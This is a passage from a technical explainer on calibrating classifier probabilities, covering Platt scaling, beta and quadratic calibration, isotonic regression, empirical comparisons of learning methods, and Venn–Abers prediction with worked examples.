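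The two targets don't bound every prediction, although *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) states that they do. In the example, they bound the predictions at the calibration scores, but a new case with a score of 2 would get 0.99, because any rising sigmoid approaches 0 and 1 at extreme scores. Softening the targets does keep the slope finite, so no prediction is exactly 0 or 1 and the log loss can't be infinite.

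The targets hardly affect the overall level of the probabilities. At the best fit, the predictions for the calibration cases add up to the sum of the targets, which always differs from the number of actual positives by less than one. In the example, the sum is 8.06 and there are 8 positives. The targets' effect on the slope shrinks with more data. With 1,000 positives, for instance, the upper target is 0.999.

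### Computing A and B reliably

Platt published pseudocode for the fit, and Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt’s Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, found several faults in it. One was a bug that used the last case's target for every case when computing the total loss. The search procedure was also not guaranteed to reach the minimum. They proved that the loss is convex in A and B, which makes such a guarantee possible because every local minimum is also a global one. The minimum is unique unless all the scores are equal.

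Other faults came from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. With A = −64, B = 0 and a score of 1, the probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁸. The computer rounds it to exactly 1, so 1 − P becomes 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Platt's code replaced that logarithm with −200. Lin and colleagues instead rewrote the loss so that it never computes 1 − P. With u = As + B and target t, the loss for one case is

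tu + ln(1 + exp(−u)) if u is 0 or more, and

(t − 1)u + ln(1 + exp(u)) if u is negative.

The two expressions are algebraically equal, but choosing between them in this way means that the exponential never exceeds 1 and cannot overflow.

They used Newton's method for the search, which calculates each step from the loss's slope and curvature. If a full step doesn't lower the loss enough, the program halves the step until it does. They also added 10⁻¹² to two entries of the curvature matrix so that the calculation works even when all the scores are equal.

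After correcting the bug in Platt's program, Lin and colleagues compared the two programs on two data sets, using 110 hyperparameter settings for each. On the sonar data, both reached the same loss. On the shuttle data, Platt's version averaged 589 overflow errors per fit, while the new version had none. The average total loss was 158.62 for Platt's version and 157.83 for the new one. The average difference is small, but some individual fits were poor. LIBSVM, a widely used support vector machine program, has included the new version since release 2.6.

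### When the log-odds are not a straight line

A correct minimum is of little use if the true curve isn't a sigmoid. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, show one case in which it is. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve, with averages m₊ and m₋ and the same variance σ². If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of a positive are

((m₊ − m₋) / σ²) × (s − (m₊ + m₋)/2),

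which is a straight line that crosses zero halfway between the averages. Unequal class sizes add a constant, which B absorbs.

Equal variances are essential to this argument. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, work out the general case. They start from a logistic regression classifier whose features follow bell curves in each class, so its log-odds z do too. If the variances of z are σ₊² and σ₋², the correct log-odds are az² + bz + c, with

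a = 1/(2σ₋²) − 1/(2σ₊²) and b = m₊/σ₊² − m₋/σ₋².

The constant c depends on the means, the variances and the class sizes. When the variances are equal, a is zero and the log-odds are linear again. Otherwise the log-odds follow a parabola, so the probability rises over one range of scores and falls over another. Suppose the classes are equally common, with means of 1 for the positives and −1 for the negatives, and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The probability of a positive is then 0.77 at z = 1 and peaks at about 0.80 near z = 1.7, but falls to 0.34 at z = 4. Few positives score as high as 4, so a case there is more likely to be one of the more widely spread negatives.

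The same algebra applies to a support vector machine's score. Platt knew of this approach but rejected it, partly because the scores often did not follow bell curves and partly because the probability could fall as the score rose. Berta and colleagues fit a, b and c by minimising the log loss on held-out cases and call the method quadratic scaling. They knew of no earlier use of the quadratic map for calibration, but *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) had already derived the same formula for recommender system scores.

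A falling probability is a fault only when the data don't support it. If high-scoring cases really are less often positive than moderate-scoring ones, a map that reverses their order is correct and improves the ranking. But a parabola fitted mostly to moderate scores can turn downward where there are hardly any calibration cases, and the map then gives the highest-scoring new cases low probabilities without evidence. Berta and colleagues found that quadratic scaling did better than the straight line on average across 2,184 experiments, but about the same when there were few calibration cases.

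Berta and colleagues also point out that using a sigmoid doesn't assume normally distributed scores, since many other pairs of distributions produce log-odds that are linear in the score, including the exponentials that Platt had in mind. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) gives conditions under which Platt scaling of a linear classifier with many features becomes calibrated as the calibration set grows.

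### Scores that gather at +1 and −1

For flexible support vector machines, more training data can make the sigmoid fit worse, because of the hinge loss. Take a case whose true probability is q. For scores between −1 and 1, its expected hinge loss is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 + s) = 1 + (1 − 2q)s.

When q is above one half, the expected loss falls until s = 1, then rises because the case might be negative. The best score is therefore 1 whether q is 0.6 or 0.9, and −1 whether q is 0.4 or 0.1. The hinge loss thus favors scores that indicate which class is more likely, but not how much more likely.

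With limited data and a penalty on complexity, the machine can't give each case its ideal score, so the scores still vary. Vovk and colleagues, drawing on earlier results by Zhang, show that the scores converge to +1 or −1 as the training set grows without limit, provided the kernel is flexible enough to approximate any continuous function and the penalty fades at a suitable rate relative to the amount of data.

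They calculate the extra log loss when true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cases whose scores gather at +1 have an average probability of 3/4, and those at −1 an average of 1/4. The best sigmoid outputs these two values, which gives a log loss of 0.811 bits (using base-2 logarithms). Predicting every true probability exactly would give 0.721 bits, so the best sigmoid's loss is about 0.09 bits higher.

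In the limit, predictions of 3/4 and 1/4 are perfectly calibrated. The 0.09 bits are refinement error, like the loss of a decision tree that puts very different cases in the same leaf. With a large but finite training set, the scores near 1 still differ slightly, and those differences may rank the cases correctly. A sigmoid can't use these differences, because one steep enough to separate the scores near 1 would send every score near −1 to almost exactly 0. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, so it might be able to use them. Vovk and colleagues see no apparent obstacle but do not prove that it succeeds.

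How much this matters in practice depends on the support vector machine. A linear one does not meet the condition on the kernel. For one with a flexible kernel, a histogram of the calibration scores would show whether they cluster at the two values.

### Probabilities, log-odds and beta calibration

Analysts soon applied Platt's map to classifiers whose scores already lie between 0 and 1, such as naive Bayes. If such a classifier is already calibrated, the map should leave its scores unchanged, but no choice of A and B does that because a sigmoid is not a straight line. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated and evenly spread between 0 and 1. With unlimited calibration data, the best fit is about A = −5.2 and B = 2.6. It turns 0.99 into 0.93 and 0.01 into 0.07, which is seven times the true probability. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) raises the same problem and adds that scores between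 0 and 1 do not suit the bell-curve assumption.

The fix is to convert each score to log-odds before fitting the sigmoid, which gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a ln(s / (1 − s)) + c.

Setting a = 1 and c = 0 leaves every probability unchanged. Values of a below 1 correct overconfidence, and values above 1 correct underconfidence. In the naive Bayes example from the charity study, five copies of one feature turned a true probability of 13.6% into a score of 93%. With a = 1/5 and c = −2.36, this map turns 93% into 13.6%. The same values also correct the score of someone for whom all five copies are evidence against giving.

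The difference also matters when an analyst discards some of the training negatives because positives are rare. If the analyst keeps a tenth of the negatives, the classifier's odds are ten times too high. A sigmoid on the log-odds corrects this exactly, with a = 1 and c = −2.30. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that a sigmoid on the raw probabilities can also be correct, but only if the classifier's outputs are distorted in a way that matches that sigmoid.

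Beta calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced, adds a third parameter. They assume that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule then gives

P = 1 / (1 + (1 − s)ᵇ / (eᶜ sᵃ)),

or, in log-odds,

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c,

where a and b are at least zero. When a = b, this is the sigmoid on log-odds, and when a = b = 1 and c = 0, it leaves the scores unchanged. With separate values, a mainly controls the correction near 0, and b the correction near 1. For example, a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0 turns 0.99 into 0.91 but leaves 0.01 practically unchanged, which suits a classifier that is overconfident only about positives. An analyst can fit the map with any logistic regression program by supplying ln s and −ln(1 − s) as two features. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so an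 analyst must first move them slightly inwards or cap the log-odds, as Berta and colleagues do at about ±90.

Kull and colleagues tested the method on 41 data sets with naive Bayes and two versions of AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees. On the version of AdaBoost that pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, Platt's map on the raw scores raised the log loss on 14 data sets, while beta calibration raised it on only one. All 14 had more than 800 cases. On the smaller data sets, AdaBoost was often so overconfident that even a curve of the wrong shape helped. On the sonar data set, which has 208 cases, Platt's map lowered the log loss from 0.941 to 0.440, and beta calibration to 0.404. The two maps performed about equally well on the other version of AdaBoost, because its scores are too close to the middle and a sigmoid on raw scores can correct that kind of distortion.

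## Ten learning methods compared on eight problems

A sigmoid corrects some distortions and worsens others, so an analyst needs to know how a learning method distorts its probabilities. In *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) examined ten methods and tried to correct each one with Platt scaling and with isotonic regression. These were single decision trees, bagged trees, random forests, boosted trees, boosted stumps (trees with one split), logistic regression, naive Bayes, support vector machines, small neural networks, and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which score a case by the labels of similar training cases.

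Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained each classifier on 4,000 cases, kept another 1,000 for calibration, and measured the results on large test sets. They also used those 1,000 cases to choose each method's hyperparameters. Their companion paper, *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012, written in 2005), describes the eight problems. One is the Adult census data. The others concern forest cover, particle physics, soybean fields in aerial images, two medical questions and two versions of letter recognition. One of the letter tasks is to pick out the letter O, and only 3% of its cases are positive.

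### Boosted trees avoid the extremes

The boosting method in the study, AdaBoost, trains trees one after another. After each tree, it raises the weights of the training cases that the tree got wrong, so those cases have more influence on the next tree. More accurate trees have larger votes, and the score is the positive class's share of the total vote.

A case scores 1 only if all the trees vote for it. But the later trees concentrate on hard cases near the boundary and can get easy cases wrong with little penalty. An obviously positive case might therefore get only 75% of the vote, although nearly all the cases like it are positive. On the forest data, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that as boosting went from 1 to 1,024 rounds, the scores moved away from 0 and 1 and gathered on either side of the decision boundary. After 1,024 rounds, the reliability diagrams for all eight problems had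 the S shape that indicates underconfidence and that a sigmoid fits well.

In theory, boosting needs no calibration set. AdaBoost in effect minimises the loss exp(−yF), where y is +1 or −1 and F is the weighted sum of the trees' votes, also counted as +1 or −1. For a case whose true probability is p, the expected loss is

p exp(−F) + (1 − p) exp(F),

which is smallest when F = ½ ln(p / (1 − p)). Solving for p gives a ready-made sigmoid,

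P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2F)),

which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana call logistic correction. They compared it with the two fitted maps and with a version of boosting that minimises the log loss directly. For this comparison they fitted the maps by three-fold cross-validation. The table gives the log loss averaged over the eight problems, apparently in base-2 logarithms.

| | Raw vote share | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Logistic correction | Boosting on log loss |
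|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted stumps | 0.607 | 0.464 | 0.466 | 0.469 | 0.491 |
| Boosted full trees | 0.484 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.560 | 0.499 |

Logistic correction works for stumps, but for full trees it is worse than no correction. Full trees can separate the training classes perfectly. F then keeps growing with further rounds, and the formula turns it into probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1. Boosting full trees on the log loss fails for the same reason. So the same kind of model can be underconfident or overconfident, depending on the loss it minimises and how the analyst computes the score. A map fitted to held-out cases does not depend on the theory being right, and it reduced the log loss of full trees by about 21%.

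### Averaged trees, logistic regression and small networks

Bagging also combines many trees, but it grows each one independently on a random resample of the training set and averages their predictions. A random forest does the same and also restricts each split to a random subset of the features, which makes the trees more varied.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain why averages like these tend to stay away from 0 and 1. Suppose a case is certain to be negative, so every tree should predict 0. Any error must be upwards, because no prediction is below 0. If each tree has a 10% chance of wrongly predicting 1, the average will be about 0.10. Adding trees makes the average steadier but doesn't bring it closer to 0. Similarly, when every tree should predict 1, all the errors are downwards. The effect is strongest in random forests because their trees vary most. In an example from the scikit-learn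 guide, a random forest's scores are most often about 0.2 or 0.9, and very rarely close to 0 or 1.

Forests can also give probabilities that are too extreme. *Random Forest Calibration* reports an experiment with 1,000 artificial cases whose classes follow bell curves, in which forests with default settings did this when the classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. The true probabilities there are close to one half, but fully grown trees fit noise in the labels. Each training case appears in about 63% of the resamples, so many trees fit the same noise and averaging does not cancel it. With more features, the trees differed more and the problem shrank.

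Logistic regression needs the least correction because it minimises the log loss on a model of the log-odds. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is zero. Without regularisation, this means that

sum of (P − Y) = 0 and sum of (P − Y)x = 0 for every feature x,

where the sums run over the training cases. The first equation makes the average prediction equal the overall rate of positives. If x is 1 for married people and 0 for everyone else, the second makes the average prediction among married people equal their own rate. These equations don't guarantee calibration at every value of P. If the risk is high for both the young and the old, a model that is linear in age can't follow it, and its probabilities will be wrong at both ends and in the middle.

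The neural networks in the study ended in a single sigmoid unit, so each was in effect a logistic regression on learned features. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compare this to a support vector machine that already has Platt's sigmoid attached. The networks were well calibrated, and recalibrating them made them slightly worse. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues later found that larger, newer networks are poorly calibrated (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017).

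### Isotonic regression, step by step

Isotonic regression finds the probabilities that minimise the squared error on the calibration set, provided only that they never fall as the score rises. The usual way to compute them is the pair-adjacent-violators algorithm, which Ayer and colleagues published in 1955. It starts by using each case's label as its probability. Whenever a group of cases has a higher value than the next group up in score, the algorithm merges the two and gives every case in the merged group their average label.

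Eight cases, sorted by score, show how it works:

| Score | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first merger | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the second | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| After the third | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

From left to right, the values first fall between 0.35 and 0.41, from 1 to 0, so those two cases merge and get the value 0.50. The values fall again between 0.60 and 0.71, so those two cases also merge and get 0.50. The case at 0.48 still has the value 1, which is now higher than the value to its right, so it joins that group. Two of the group's three cases are positive, so its value becomes 0.67. The values no longer fall anywhere, so the algorithm stops. Once the cases are sorted, the computing time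 is proportional to their number.

The output is a staircase because all the cases in a group share one value. The method resembles histogram binning, except that it derives the number of bins and their boundaries from the data. For a new score that falls between two steps, common implementations draw a straight line between them, as Silva Filho and colleagues describe. A score of 0.45 here would get about 0.60.

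Only the order of the scores matters. Changing 0.88 to 0.99 would leave all eight probabilities the same, and so would replacing every score with its log-odds, a change that matters a great deal for a sigmoid.

Under any proper loss, the best single forecast for a group is the average of its labels. Brümmer and du Preez (2013), in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules*, prove something stronger. Among all maps that never fall, this staircase has the lowest total loss on the calibration cases for every proper loss in a very broad class. The class includes the cost of yes-or-no decisions at any fixed threshold, so an analyst need not know the costs of errors before fitting the map. They also give the solution as a formula. The probability of case t is

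the maximum over i ≤ t of the minimum over j ≥ t of r(i, j),

where r(i, j) is the proportion of positives among cases i to j. For the fifth case above, the best starting point is i = 5. The proportions from there are 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the smallest is 2/3.

*PAV and the ROC Convex Hull* (Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil, 2007) shows that the algorithm is equivalent to a method from the analysis of rankings. A ROC curve plots the share of positives a classifier catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, as the threshold falls. Each straight piece of a string stretched tightly over the top of this curve corresponds to one step of the staircase.

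The steps at the ends of the staircase are too extreme. All negatives that score below the lowest positive form a step at exactly 0, and all positives that score above the highest negative form a step at exactly 1. In the example, a new case with a score of 0.05 gets a probability of 0 on the evidence of two cases. If it turns out positive, the log loss is infinite. More data make these steps less important but don't remove them. Suppose the highest-scoring cases are really positive 90% of the time. On average, nine positives would still score above the highest negative, and all nine would get a probability of 1. They make up 9% of a calibration set of 100 cases and 0.9% of a set of 1,000. The usual remedy is to raise the 0s and lower the 1s slightly, as Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana did before computing log losses.

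Cases in the same group get the same probability, as in histogram binning, so a user who also needs to rank cases has to keep the original scores.

### How many calibration cases each map needs

Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, so it can also fit noise. To see how much data it needs, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the calibration set for boosted trees from 32 cases to 8,192, doubling it each time, with ten trials on each problem. Calibrating on even very small sets reduced the squared error. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression with fewer than about 2,000 cases.

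For learning methods in general, the 2005 study's crossing point was lower, at about 1,000 cases according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions* (Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina, 2008). The scikit-learn guide repeats this figure as a rule of thumb, stating that isotonic regression does as well as or better than a sigmoid above it.

The number of calibration cases isotonic regression needs to overtake a sigmoid depends on how well the sigmoid fits. A sigmoid suits boosted trees, so isotonic regression can improve on it only a little there and needs many cases to match it. With 1,000 calibration cases, isotonic regression was already somewhat better for naive Bayes, single trees, bagged trees, nearest neighbours, logistic regression and neural networks. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana suggest that a sigmoid is probably the wrong shape for these methods.

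On the perfectly calibrated scores from the previous section, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best sigmoid adds about 0.001 to the Brier loss, however large the calibration set. By a standard large-sample approximation, isotonic regression adds about 0.002 with 1,000 cases and 0.0005 with 8,000, so it does better than the sigmoid somewhere above 2,000 cases. Leaving the scores alone would add nothing, which is why recalibrating a good neural network with either method could harm it.

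A rule based on the number of cases also doesn't account for how many are positive. A thousand cases of the letter O problem contain 30 positives, so isotonic regression can fit at most about 30 steps above 0, and most of them would be based on very few positives. The rule is also based on squared error. Log loss penalizes false certainty more heavily, so isotonic regression may need more cases to do well on log loss, depending on how the analyst treats the steps at 0 and 1.

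### The rankings before and after calibration

Random forests, neural networks and bagged trees gave the best probabilities before calibration. After calibration, boosted trees had the lowest squared error and log loss of the ten methods, followed by support vector machines, random forests, neural networks and bagged trees.

| Method | Raw scores | Effect of calibration on 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
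| Boosted trees | too close to the middle | large improvement, from poor to best |
| Support vector machines | too close to the middle | large improvement |
| Boosted stumps | too close to the middle | large improvement, but well behind boosted trees |
| Naive Bayes | too extreme | large improvement, but still behind the leaders |
| Random forests | somewhat too close to the middle | small improvement |
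| Bagged trees | nearly calibrated | little change |
| Neural networks | nearly calibrated | slightly worse |

Nearest neighbours, single trees and logistic regression gained much less than the first four methods in the table.

Boosted trees rose so far after calibration because they ranked the cases very well and most of their error was calibration error. Naive Bayes also gained a lot, but refinement error kept it behind the leaders. An analyst who compared the methods by log loss before calibration would have rejected the best one.

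Part of the improvement for support vector machines comes from a weak baseline. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana rescaled the raw scores to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range. They call this a poor method and say they used it only for comparison.

### What later studies revised

These findings are about the models of 2005, trained on a few thousand cases. Three years later, Caruana and colleagues tested ten methods on eleven problems with 761 to 685,569 features and validation sets of 1,100 to 43,200 cases. Boosted trees still did best up to about 4,000 features, but random forests did best above that and overall. The two were nearly equal on squared error. When they redrew the eleven problems at random many times, random forests came first in 33% of the draws and boosted trees in 31%. A ranking based on eight problems could easily have put a different method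 first.

The choice of method also matters less on some problems than these rankings suggest. On the charity mailing list, one of the eleven problems, all ten methods came within about 0.15% of one another on the standardised squared-error measure.

Caruana and colleagues also revised the warning about recalibration. On their problems, recalibration "never hurts and almost always helps", even for neural networks and logistic regression. They suspect larger validation sets and harder problems explain the difference. They add that isotonic regression beat both Platt scaling and no calibration on most problems, and take this as confirmation of the 2005 result.

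That last comparison is weaker than it looks. They chose among the three options by performance on the validation set, and they appear to have fitted the maps to the same cases. If so, isotonic regression was certain to have the lowest squared error, because it minimizes squared error among all maps that never fall, and these include both a rising sigmoid and the unchanged scores. Only the test set can show whether the advantage is real. Large validation sets make a real advantage more plausible, but the problem with the rarest positives had only about 31 positives among its 18,400 validation cases.

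The small improvement that calibration gave random forests in 2005 has not been replicated consistently. *Random Forest Calibration* compared several maps, including Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression, on 30 real data sets. None of them improved the forests consistently, and a forest with well-chosen hyperparameters often matched or beat the best of them. Growing five times as many trees worked about as well as tuning on these data, and even the forest with default settings was in the leading group on Brier loss. The calibrated forests were at a disadvantage because one tenth of their data was set aside for calibration. But any analyst with a fixed amount of labelled data must also set some aside to calibrate, and when a method's scores are already nearly right, those cases may be more useful for training.

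## Venn–Abers prediction: two isotonic fits for each new case

Isotonic regression can give a probability of 0 or 1 based on one or two calibration cases, and the usual remedy of moving those values slightly away from 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Vovk (2012), in *Venn predictors and isotonic regression*, responded to evidence of poor calibration with a method that fits isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the case were negative and once as if it were positive. The two fits give two probabilities, and the gap between them shows how much the prediction depends on the label assumed for the new case. Vovk and Petej (2012) developed and tested the method in *Venn-Abers Predictors*.

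Venn predictors, an older family of methods, sort cases into groups and report the proportion of positives in the new case's group, computed once for each label the new case could have. "Abers" comes from the initials of Ayer, Brunk, Ewing, Reid and Silverman, who devised the pair-adjacent-violators algorithm.

### The two fits

The original version also retrains the classifier twice for each new case, which is slow. The inductive version, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2015, trains it only once:

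1. Divide the labelled data into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the classifier on the proper training set.
3. Compute the scores of the calibration cases and of the new case.
4. Add the new case to the calibration set with the label 0, fit isotonic regression, and call the new case's fitted value p₀.
5. Change the new case's label to 1, fit again, and call its fitted value p₁.

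Both p₀ and p₁ are estimates of the probability that the new case is positive, and p₀ is always the lower of the two.

Suppose five calibration cases have scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and labels of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and a new case has a score of 0.95. Ordinary isotonic regression gives it a probability of 1, because the nearest case below it is positive. The two fits give the following values:

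| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, new case as 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Labels, new case as 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | **1** |

If the new case is labelled 0, it merges with the positive case at 0.9, and their average is 0.5. If it is labelled 1, no cases merge at the top, so its fitted value is 1. The pair is therefore 0.5 and 1.

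### Merging the pair into one probability

Vovk and Petej advise users to keep both numbers, since the gap is informative. Most decisions and all the usual losses need a single probability p, however. They choose p to limit the regret, which is the extra log loss from predicting p instead of the value from the fit with the correct label. If the case is negative, the correct fit gave p₀ and the regret is

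ln(1 − p₀) − ln(1 − p).

If it is positive, the correct fit gave p₁ and the regret is

ln p₁ − ln p.

Raising p increases the first regret and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens when (1 − p₀)/(1 − p) = p₁/p, which gives

p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁).

In the example, p = 1/(1 − 0.5 + 1) = 2/3. The regret is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, whichever label is correct. In general, the regret is ln(1 + p₁ − p₀), so when p₀ and p₁ differ by 0.01, the regret from merging them is at most about 0.01.

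The same argument with the Brier loss gives p = p₁ + p₀²/2 − p₁²/2, which is 0.625 here. In experiments by Vovk and colleagues, the two rules performed almost identically.

The pair depends only on where the new score falls among the calibration scores, and five calibration scores leave six possible positions:

| New score | Ordinary isotonic regression | p₀ | p₁ | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
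| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | between 0 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | between 0.5 and 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.60 |
| above 0.9 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |

Vovk and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such a table in advance, in time proportional to the number of calibration cases once they are sorted. Each new case then needs only a binary search, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million calibration scores.

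### The guarantee and its proof

Let Y be the new case's true label, and let P be p₁ if Y is 1 and p₀ if Y is 0. If the calibration cases and the new case are independent and come from the same distribution, then

E[Y given P] = P.

The probability from the fit with the correct label is perfectly calibrated. This holds exactly for a calibration set of any size and for any classifier trained and tuned without the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that a weaker condition is enough, namely that every ordering of the cases is equally likely.

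The proof relies on the new case being interchangeable with the calibration cases. Suppose the six cases in the example have true labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Isotonic regression on all six gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Someone who knows the six scores and labels but not which case is new must consider each case equally likely to be the new one. The classifier trained on none of them, and isotonic regression ignores their order of arrival.

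Suppose the observer learns that the new case's fitted value is 0.5. The new case is then either the one at 0.5 or the one at 0.7. One of these two is positive, so the new case is positive with probability exactly 0.5. The same reasoning works for every step of the staircase, because each step's value is the proportion of positives among its cases. It also works for every collection of six cases, and therefore on average over all of them.

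Vovk and Petej prove that, under mild technical conditions, any method that has the same guarantee and ignores the order of the training cases must include both probabilities from some Venn predictor in its output. Such a method therefore cannot keep the guarantee for every distribution if it outputs only one probability.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The user does not know Y, so cannot tell which of the two probabilities is calibrated. A method that returned 0 and 1 for every case would also satisfy the guarantee, because P would equal Y. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, note that histogram binning with one case per bin gives this useless result. Petej and Vovk (2026), in *Inductive Venn–Abers and related regressors*, therefore describe the interval from p₀ to p₁ as approximately calibrated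 only if it is narrow enough.

Even a narrow interval may not contain the true probability for a particular case. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* states that the interval is guaranteed to contain it, and *CPSign*, a paper on software for predicting the properties of chemicals, states that one of the two numbers is the true probability. A simple example contradicts both claims. Suppose half of all cases have a 90% chance of being positive and the other half a 10% chance, but a poor classifier gives them all the same score. With 999 calibration cases, 500 of them positive, the pair is 0.500 and 0.501 for every case. The Venn–Abers guarantee still holds, even though each case's true probability is 0.1 or 0.9.

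Covering the true probability is much harder. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a theorem for features that vary continuously, so that no two cases are exactly alike. Without assumptions about the distribution, any interval that contains the true probability 95% of the time must also contain the label at least 95% of the time. The label is 0 or 1, so an interval such as 0.4 to 0.6 would never contain it.

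The guarantee also averages over the random choice of calibration set, as van der Laan and Alaa emphasise. Suppose a classifier gives every patient the same score, 80% of patients are positive, and a hospital calibrates on five of them. About one such calibration set in 20 contains exactly two positives. With that set, the hospital would give every later patient the pair 2/6 and 3/6, both far too low. The guarantee still holds because errors in other calibration sets balance this one, but the hospital's own probabilities remain wrong. A larger calibration set reduces this problem. Under conditions that van der Laan and Alaa set out, the squared calibration error of each fit shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of calibration cases, so eight times as many cases reduce it to about a quarter.

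Merging the pair loses the guarantee. If all the scores are equal and K of the n calibration cases are positive, the pair is K/(n + 1) and (K + 1)/(n + 1), and the merged probability is (K + 1)/(n + 2). This is the Laplace correction from the charity study, and here too it moves estimates too far towards one half when positives are rare. With a true rate of 5%, the merged probability averages about 9% for 20 calibration cases and 5.1% for 1,000, so the bias matters mainly for small calibration sets.

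### Reading the gap

As the calibration set grows, each step of the isotonic fit usually contains more cases, so one extra label changes its average less and the two probabilities are closer together. If 100 calibration cases share the new case's score and 50 of them are positive, the two probabilities are 50/101 and 51/101, provided that this group doesn't merge with its neighbours. With ten such cases, five of them positive, they are 5/11 and 6/11. *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the gap widens when a small calibration set leads isotonic regression to overfit.

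A narrow gap shows that one more label would hardly change the answer. It doesn't show that the answer is accurate, because the gap is not a confidence interval. In the example with 100 cases, the gap is only 0.01 wide, but the random error of a proportion based on 100 cases is about 0.05, so the true rate at that score could easily be 0.45 or 0.55.

More calibration data may not narrow the gap between p₀ and p₁ at the ends of the scale. Suppose the highest-scoring cases have a 90% chance of being positive. For a new case that scores above all the calibration cases, p₁ is always 1 and p₀ is usually around 0.9, however large the calibration set is. The merged value is about 0.91, whereas ordinary isotonic regression would often give 1.

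In the original version, the gap also reflects how much the classifier changes when the new case is added to its training set. A very flexible classifier can produce a wide gap even with a huge amount of data. The inductive version keeps the classifier fixed, so its gap doesn't reflect this instability.

Boger, Chithrananda and colleagues (2025), in *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees*, used the gap between the two fits to check calibration for a protein-search program, Protein-Vec. Nearly all the program's similarity scores lie between 0.9995 and 1, which makes them hard to interpret, so the team converted them into probabilities that two proteins belong to exactly the same families. The two fits almost agreed, which the team took as evidence of good calibration, and the expected calibration error was also low. However, a small gap is not evidence that new proteins resemble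 those in the calibration set, as the method assumes. The team applied their methods to genes that earlier searches had failed to match with any known gene, and for these the assumption is open to doubt.

If p₀ and p₁ are on the same side of a fixed decision threshold, any way of merging them leads to the same decision. If the threshold lies between them, the decision depends on the merging rule, and more calibration data or a second opinion may be worthwhile.

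### Bounds and cross-validation

A calibration set with k₊ positives and k₋ negatives limits how extreme the probabilities can be. When the new case has the label 1, the worst that can happen is that it merges with all the negatives and no other positive, so p₁ is at least 1/(k₋ + 1). Similarly, p₀ is at most k₊/(k₊ + 1). Putting these limits into the merging rule shows that p always lies between

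1/(k₋ + 2) and (k₊ + 1)/(k₊ + 2).

These limits equal Platt's softened targets. Unlike a sigmoid's predictions, merged Venn–Abers probabilities never go beyond them, so the log loss is never infinite. In the five-case example, the limits are 0.20 and 0.75. The letter O problem's calibration set has about 30 positives, so no letter can get a merged probability above 31/32, or about 97%.

A reviewer of the 2015 paper suggested a way to control extreme probabilities with less computation. It adds two artificial cases to the calibration set, a negative with an infinitely high score and a positive with an infinitely low one, and fits isotonic regression once. In the example, the new case at 0.95 would get a probability of 0.5. This method has no guarantee comparable to that of Venn–Abers prediction.

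The inductive version trains the classifier on only part of the data. Vovk and colleagues' cross version uses all of it through cross-validation, with each of K folds as the calibration set in turn, which gives K pairs for each new case. The merging rule again equalises the total regret under the two labels, and the result is

p = GM(p₁) / (GM(1 − p₀) + GM(p₁)),

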